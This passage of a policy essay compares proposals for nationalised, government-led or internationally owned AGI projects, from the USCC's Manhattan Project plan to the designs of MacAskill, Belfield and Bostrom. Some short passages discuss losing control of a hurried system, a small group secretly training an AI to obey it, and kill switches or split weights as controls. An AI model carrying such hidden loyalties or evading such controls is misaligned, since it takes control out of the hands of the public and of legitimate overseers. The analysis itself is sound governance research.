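In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He relies partly on statements by people inside the companies, such as Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman asks why people who believe this keep building AI. Others suspect that such warnings are meant to raise share prices, and Ackerman points out that the public has no way to tell whether that suspicion is right.

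Ackerman also criticizes a bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because the threshold applies only to one emergency power, and the ordinary laws on negligence and homicide would still apply below it. California's SB 53 uses almost the same numbers to define a catastrophic risk. The point about secrecy is much stronger, because the companies hold the most important facts about frontier models.

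But nationalisation would not necessarily reveal those facts. Governments classify their weapons programmes, and voters know little about them. Public ownership would not ensure restraint either, since the Pentagon spent 2026 trying to remove a company's limits on autonomous weapons. Ackerman's comparison supports strict public control over the most dangerous models, and inspectors with legal powers could provide much of that control without government ownership.

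The left is also divided over nationalizing AI. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict mass job losses cannot complain if the public claims half their companies, and that there is a good case for taking more. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), a reply in the same magazine, holds that employers use AI to make labour cheaper and concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change this. The reply identifies a real tension, because a public fund earns more when AI companies replace more workers.

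In March 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Four months later, OpenAI was reportedly offering the government a 5% stake.

### Britain's smaller version

Britain already invests in AI companies, though on a much smaller scale than the American plans or China's state funds. Its government set up the Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 with £500 million, and has since added £140 million. The fund usually invests £1 million to £10 million in a young company. It can also provide up to a million hours of chip time on public supercomputers and speed up visas for foreign staff.

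By July it had backed four companies, including Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded to build systems that learn for themselves instead of imitating human data.

Investments of this size avoid most of the problems in the American debate. The companies want the money, and the government would lose little if one failed, so it has no strong reason to rescue them or to weaken a safety rule for their sake. The investments also give the government very little influence. A million chip-hours is about 1.5% of what the 10^26-operation run would take, and some British investors have called the whole fund a drop in the ocean. The fund may help a few laboratories start in Britain, but it cannot keep them there if they later need billions from American investors.

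## Proposals for a government-led or internationally owned project

Britain's fund takes small stakes in companies it does not run. Other proposals would have a government, or several together, own or direct the project that builds AGI. Nobody has tried this, so the evidence comes from older projects in other fields and from arguments about how states and companies would behave.

### A new Manhattan Project

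The best-known proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member body that advises Congress. Its *2024 Report to Congress* recommended, as its top priority, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, which would require suppliers to fill the project's orders before anyone else's.

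The US Army took over American atomic bomb research in 1942 because the government feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them building or running factories. Companies did much of the work under contract. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus one dollar, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb.

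Almost no elected officials could oversee the Manhattan Project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how the government kept part of its funding in a trust account hidden from Congress, the cabinet and the vice-president. Harry Truman learned what the project was for only after Roosevelt's death made him president.

The analogy fits contracting fairly well. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the AGI programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan and Apollo projects had with industry. On this reading, the commission wanted the government to become a very large customer of the existing laboratories, perhaps without building a new state laboratory.

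The comparison with the Manhattan Project works much less well for funding and motive. In 1942 no company would have paid to develop an atomic bomb, because it could not have sold one, whereas AI companies have customers and investors. Alphabet alone spent more on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026 than the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Alphabet's spending is also larger relative to the size of the economy. It expects to invest $200 billion in 2026, while the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, which would be around $125 billion today.

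The companies also already employ the frontier researchers. A government could speed up permits, power supplies and security, but it could not quickly train more researchers or produce more chips. While TSMC's factories are full, a DX rating mostly moves chips from companies to the government. If the companies were the project's contractors, many of those chips would return to the same laboratories, with the government paying for them.

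Gibbons (2026) reports in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misdirecting policy. They do usefully draw attention to how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually help others harm millions. But this concern is a reason to oppose a national project, which would move decisions about releasing models from several executives to a government whose president already has sole authority over nuclear weapons.

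When Axios asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that people would have to confront the risks along the way. His answer gives a reason to care who owns AGI, but it doesn't show that the owner could control it.

Sam Altman said in March 2026 that AGI might be better as a government project. He had been attracted to the idea since at least May 2015, when he asked Elon Musk, in the email that led to OpenAI, whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". However, he wanted a non-profit to hold the technology for the world and the staff to earn start-up-like pay if the project worked. OpenAI found that combination hard to keep without public money.

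### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, analyse centralisation in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They compare a world in which one project does all Western AGI development with a world in which several projects continue, looking at racing, the concentration of power, and theft.

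#### Racing at home

A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so its managers would have less reason to skimp on safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect this gain to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might still race one another and a government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in rivals' systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

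The events of 2026 make Hadshar and Davidson's hope for regulation look optimistic. Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked for help in slowing down together, and the government's main response was a voluntary accord that does not limit the pace of development. Hadshar and Davidson had said they could be wrong about regulation, because it is hard to regulate such a young field well. If governments cannot regulate the race between companies, the case for a single project becomes stronger.

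#### Racing with China

Merging the American companies could reduce the pressure on America to hurry by increasing its lead over China. Suppose that American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and Chinese ones in 31. America could then pause for almost seven months near the end and still be first. If a merger brought the American date forward to month 18 and the Chinese date stayed the same, the possible pause would grow to 13 months. But if China responded by merging its own laboratories and reached AGI in month 25, the lead would shrink back to seven months, and everyone would have six months less to prepare.

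The size of the American speed-up is uncertain too. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had roughly three times OpenAI's computing capacity. With the research staff of only one company, tripling compute in Greenblatt's equation for software progress gives

3^0.45 ≈ 1.64

or about 64% faster progress. Merging the staff as well could add to this. On the same equation, however, the whole gain would disappear if bureaucracy and resignations cut the project's effective research labour to about 40% of one leading company's. That would be a severe loss, but it is conceivable if researchers disliked working for the government and left.

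Hadshar and Davidson add that China might try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop and use its lead for safety work. They conclude that the project could either increase or reduce racing with China overall.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a country should want to race at all. They set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which higher numbers are better. With the United States and China as the players, and the American result given first, it looks like this:

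| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

As with the AI companies, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes catastrophes more likely, even for the winner. A hurried developer might lose control of its system, and a country that feared permanent domination might start a war to prevent it. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate everyone else. Suppose the risks of racing reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5 and the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. Holding back is then better if the other side holds back (3 against 2.5), and racing is better only if the other side races (1 against 0).

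In that situation, each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so one government's public commitment to race can lead the other to race too. The USCC's proposal has this problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the argument is less useful to a government that is sure its rival is racing, but they don't think an AGI race has begun.

#### Concentrated power

A single project would have more resources than any of its predecessors and fewer outsiders able to check it. Today a company's rivals employ people who understand its technology well enough to notice when something is wrong. Competition also pushes each company to sell its best models widely and cheaply, while a monopoly could keep them for itself or its government.

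Hadshar and Davidson worry most about a coup. A small group in charge of the only advanced AI could use it to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. The group might also train the AI to obey it secretly, and with no rival laboratories, fewer experts could discover this. The project's designers could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by limiting the project's legal powers. But these safeguards would be less reliable than a company's need to keep selling to survive, because a government can drop a rule once it becomes inconvenient.

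The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives this argument some support. Anthropic could publicly refuse the Pentagon's terms and take the government to court because it was a separate company. In a single state project, the same disagreement might have stayed internal. But the Pentagon soon had another supplier, so having several developers did much more to protect one company's right to refuse than to limit what the military could get.

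#### Theft

A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more money to spend on each. Suppose that three companies each have a 10% chance of losing their best model to thieves in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

One project with a 10% risk would be much safer. But it would also be the only target worth attacking, and if concentrated spying raised its risk to 27%, the advantage would be gone. A large project would also have many people and buildings, each of which would give attackers another way in.

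The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for keeping such a project secure. It had guards, censorship and strict limits on what each worker could know, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. State security might stop ordinary criminals but fail against the most capable rival. Hadshar and Davidson similarly expect a central AI project to do more to keep models from smaller groups than from China.

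Companies' security is currently weak, however. Belfield cites a 2024 study for the research organisation RAND that defined five levels of security and found that no AI company had reached even the third, which should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a leading state requires the fifth. Staff might then have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and ask permission to travel to conferences, and many foreign researchers could lose their jobs. Few companies would accept this unless their rivals did too. A government could impose these measures on every company without merging them, so the need for security is a better argument for regulation than for a single project.

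#### Their conclusion

Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad, but they tentatively guess that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. This guess depends partly on their view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably accept a greater risk of a coup for a better chance of slowing AI development.

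Some people reply that a single project is coming anyway, so the sensible thing is to design it well. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop, two developers can split the revenue and both make money. A leader could still pull far ahead once AI does most AI research. They suggest that governments could prevent this by making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

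### Safety rules for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the American government should centralise development, and asks what would make it less dangerous if it did. Her seven features are:

- rules and protected channels for reporting dangerous abilities to the project's leaders
- risk thresholds beyond which work must stop, with emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders can start
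- an expert board that Congress empowers to approve or block new models
- internal auditors, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks
- a geopolitics division that prepares for theft, military threats or a rival's AGI
- a project to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI
- limits on how far AI systems may speed up the project's own research

The reporting rules are the most concrete. Technical teams would report every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on a set list, and after each increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI's framework then called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase would therefore lead to about six rounds of tests at OpenAI,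 three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. The alarm system could copy CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time such a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Fast reporting helps only if someone is willing to stop the project. By late 1944 American investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the original reason for the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost all his colleagues stayed. With formal checkpoints, someone would at least have had to defend the decision to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leaders of the proposed AGI project to keep the option of giving up the race if they find they cannot make AGI safe.

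The board would be stronger than OpenAI's was in 2023, because unhappy staff could not threaten to leave together for a rival with plenty of chips. But even if it could stop an ambitious engineer, it may be unable to stop the president, who heads the government that owns the project. Congress can write protections for board members into law, but in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies despite such protections.

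### Four ways to share a project

Spreading ownership across countries would make it harder for one president to control AGI alone. William MacAskill sketches a treaty for this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the satellite consortium whose history he and Hadshar tell in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. Bostrom's model in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave companies in charge but spread their shares around the world.

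| | Intelsat, 1964 | Coalition project (MacAskill) | Allied partnership (Belfield) | Open global investment (Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Member countries | Member countries and some private investors | The US, its allies and companies | Shareholders worldwide |
| Who decides | The US, with some allied votes on important matters | The US on most matters; other founders can block major ones | The US, after consulting the others | Managers and voting shareholders, under government rules |
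| Who benefits | Members, through service and returns | Investors, and countries that stop frontier training | The US first, then allies and companies | Shareholders, and governments that tax them |
| Why companies join | Contracts | Contracts for very large training runs | Profit and access to the best chips | They keep their business and gain protection from seizure |
| Why states join | Technology and a say | Fear of exclusion; shared costs and chips | A project few could afford alone | Profits and votes without a laboratory of their own |

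#### Intelsat

The United States led in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a global system alone. It shared the system because President Kennedy wanted a political success against the Soviet Union in poorer countries, where an American monopoly would have looked bad. It also needed foreign governments' permission for the ground stations that received the signals.

Intelsat's first members signed an interim agreement in 1964, two years after Congress had created Comsat, the private company that represented the United States. Each member invested and voted roughly in proportion to its expected use. That gave the United States about 60% of the votes, and new members joining could not reduce its share below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. On matters such as budgets and launches, this fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement.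 Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so European governments could delay these decisions but could not block them if those three countries voted with the United States.

Comsat managed the system, and other companies competed to build the satellites. The first was launched in 1965, and by 1969 Intelsat covered the world. AT&T had favoured lower satellites, which moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. The US government pushed instead for satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because poorer countries could use them more cheaply. Unlike Japan's Fifth Generation planners, these officials chose a technical path that turned out well.

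American control of Intelsat was designed to be temporary. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973, which capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management away from Comsat. Competing satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of the business, the end of the Cold War removed the political motive, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001. The Luxembourg satellite company SES bought what remained in 2025.

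MacAskill and Hadshar treat this as proof that countries can quickly and jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value. That is fair, but the armed forces had separate satellites for their secret work, whereas the same AGI system could write advertisements and plan cyberattacks. The United States also gave up votes partly because it expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage might grow, giving it less reason to keep a promise to share control later.

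The allies have more leverage over AI, in one respect, than they had over satellites. America needs chips from Taiwan and the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for producing them, whereas it did not need European technology to launch satellites.

#### MacAskill's coalition

MacAskill would start with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have important parts of the chip industry. Members would ban frontier AI training outside the project. The project would hire companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

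The monopoly is meant to give the project time. With no Western rival and a long lead over everyone else, the project could pause for months as AI approached superintelligence, and could develop uses such as medical research before military ones. MacAskill would accept AGI arriving earlier in return for that control. The plan therefore speeds up development first in the hope of slowing it later, but if the project lost its lead or became unwilling to pause, only the speed-up would happen.

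The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that gave up frontier training, half split equally and half by population. Countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing the values it is trained to follow would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

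The founders' vote is the main safeguard against the United States deciding alone. If private investors bought the whole 23%, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 68% of the vote, enough to pass the two-thirds test by itself. But it would still need the support of five of the eight other founders, so any four of them could block a decision.

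Votes would mean little if the United States took over the data centres once AGI worked. MacAskill would therefore put half of them in other member countries and give every founder's leaders access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, which nobody could use unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are better guarantees than a signed agreement. But if any one government could use the switches alone, a frightened or blackmailed member could shut down everything. Bostrom describes a safer version for his own plan. No country could stop the data centres alone, but a large enough share of a group, perhaps two-thirds, could stop them by no longer sending a coded approval.

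It is hard to see why the United States would agree. The incentives MacAskill lists are shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. He concedes that many of these demands are very unlikely to be met today, and expects them to become realistic only if leaders believe that superintelligence is close.

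Cost sharing may also matter less than he thinks. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy about 7 × 10^29 operations, roughly 7,000 times as many as the example run priced earlier. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that example. Running experiments and serving customers also take enormous amounts of compute, but private investors have been willing to pay for it.

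Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants China to be able to join. That would exclude the place that makes almost all leading AI chips, and give Taiwan's government little reason to risk angering China for the project's sake. He is tentative about the whole plan, and his main concerns are bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power.

#### The allied partnership

Belfield compares his proposed partnership to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. An American company led that work, other companies had subcontracts, and allies paid for different levels of access. The AI partnership would begin with a pilot, in which governments and companies would order the next generation of chips in advance and train one frontier model in the United States under strict security. They would expand the partnership only if the pilot went well. Licensed companies in each member country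 could then adapt the model and sell access to it.

Companies would probably prefer the partnership to nationalisation, because they could still profit from frontier AI. If the pilot succeeded, they would also have little choice but to join, because chipmakers would sell their newest chips mainly or only to the partnership, and other developers would have to wait for the previous generation. Belfield thinks nationalisation is unlikely, partly because it would be so expensive. At their valuations in mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have cost about $1.8 trillion. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) would give the owners "$20 and bus fare", but the American constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property.

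Belfield ranks his plan above both private and purely national projects for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second of the three for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and those on safety and misuse depend on allies having real influence. Yet he expects the American government to make the final decisions, with allies free to object or leave.

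Leaving is a weak threat for a country that has already paid and has no alternative. The F-35 programme shows that the lead country would be in charge when members disagree. Turkey had invested more than $1 billion and was making parts for the aircraft when the United States expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. The American objection was reasonable, because the Russian system might have collected data on the F-35, but Turkey had no vote that could have prevented its expulsion.

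Even a written veto may not last. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec that neither country would use the atomic bomb without the other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. Belfield overlooks this when he treats the wartime allies as having no part in decisions about the bomb. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of the agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. A partnership on AGI would therefore need a treaty that legislatures had openly approved.

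#### Open global investment

Bostrom doubts that governments can create a trustworthy new institution before AGI arrives, so he proposes using one that already works, the public company. One or more AGI companies would sell shares to people, pension funds and governments everywhere, including China, perhaps with each country limited to 20%. The host government would set safety rules, could stop a dangerous release, and would promise not to seize the company or impose special taxes on it. Placing some data centres abroad would make this promise harder to break.

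Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American state project, which would exclude the 96% of people who live elsewhere. He measures the difference with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If 4.2% of the world's people owned a project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be

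1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

He estimates the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal, though slightly less so. Taxes on profits would spread the gains further.

The comparison works better for money than for power. Bostrom suggests classes of shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share, though he offers the numbers only as an illustration. If founders held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. A poor American would also have one vote in the election that chose who ran a state project, but none in a company whose shares she couldn't afford.

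Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 was close to a trial of Bostrom's plan. People far beyond Silicon Valley can now own part of a leading AI developer and may profit from it, but the founders' special share leaves them almost no control. The listing also shows that the plan could begin with little change, which Bostrom counts as one of its main advantages.

His plan for rival states looks less practical. He hopes Chinese investors with a share in the profits would feel less need to race, though he expects only a small effect for now. The United States limits American investment in Chinese AI and China has begun to vet American investors, so both governments are moving away from shared ownership. The United States has also shown it will force out a foreign owner. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent to sell its American business or face a ban, and the Supreme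 Court upheld it in January 2025.

### Legitimacy and restraint against feasibility

MacAskill and Bostrom disagree mostly about which danger to accept. MacAskill fears that a single country, or companies racing under weak rules, would make decisions for everyone, so he wants elected governments to have authority over AGI and enough of a monopoly to slow its development. Bostrom thinks even a perfect institution can't protect anyone if it is never created, and negotiating a treaty could take longer than building AGI. Property law is old, many powerful people depend on it, and it can be used immediately.

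Bostrom is right about the obstacles to international ownership. The closest precedent is the plan the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under it, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own research while America still had the weapon. MacAskill's proposal avoids this problem by starting with friendly countries, but it depends on China accepting a share of the benefits from a project that America dominates.

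Bostrom wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they will oppose nationalisation. The weakness in his argument is that the same shares would give them a reason to oppose a long pause, a strict safety rule or anything else that lowers their price. He also allows for a version in which governments help a single company by restricting its rivals, and he suggests placing officials inside it. That company could slow down more easily, but the arrangement would concentrate power in much the same way as a state project and would need most of the same political will, which he considers scarce.

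MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, acknowledge that not much may happen after someone builds AGI, because competitors catch up and practical obstacles slow its effects. In that case Bostrom's plan looks better, since a monopoly would have serious drawbacks and prevent little. If the first AGI quickly led to something far more powerful, the ability to stop would matter more than any gain to shareholders, and MacAskill's plan would be worth much more effort.

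Both plans depend on the United States keeping its commitments when it would be most tempted to break them. To enforce those commitments, MacAskill relies on kill switches and divided weights, and Bostrom on investors' influence and assets abroad. Physical controls would bind a government more tightly, so an American president would probably refuse them. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, even though membership required far less of it than either plan would.

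MacAskill wrote his treaty mainly so that a good version would be ready if a shock changed political opinion. Companies could meanwhile keep selling shares, as Bostrom recommends, and Bostrom thinks governments could add treaties later. But once pension funds and millions of savers own AGI companies, a treaty that bans frontier training outside one project would wipe out much of their investment, and they could use votes and lobbyists to oppose it.
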